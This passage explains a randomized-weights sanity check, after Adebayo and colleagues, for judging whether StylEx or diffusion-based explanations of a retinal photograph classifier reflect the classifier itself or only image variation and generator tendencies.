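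The last check uses a classifier with random weights. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed it for heatmaps in 2018, and it would work for image generators too. For StylEx, a researcher would replace the retinal classifier's weights with random numbers, train a new generator with this random classifier and repeat the search. The random classifier's outputs would probably need rescaling first, so that it split the photographs into two classes. If exudates and cotton wool spots ranked highest again, the list would mostly reflect what varies in retinal photographs and what the generator draws easily. If the list changed, the researcher would learn only that the classifier has some influence on it. The check takes much less computation for the diffusion method, because the same diffusion model works with both classifiers.
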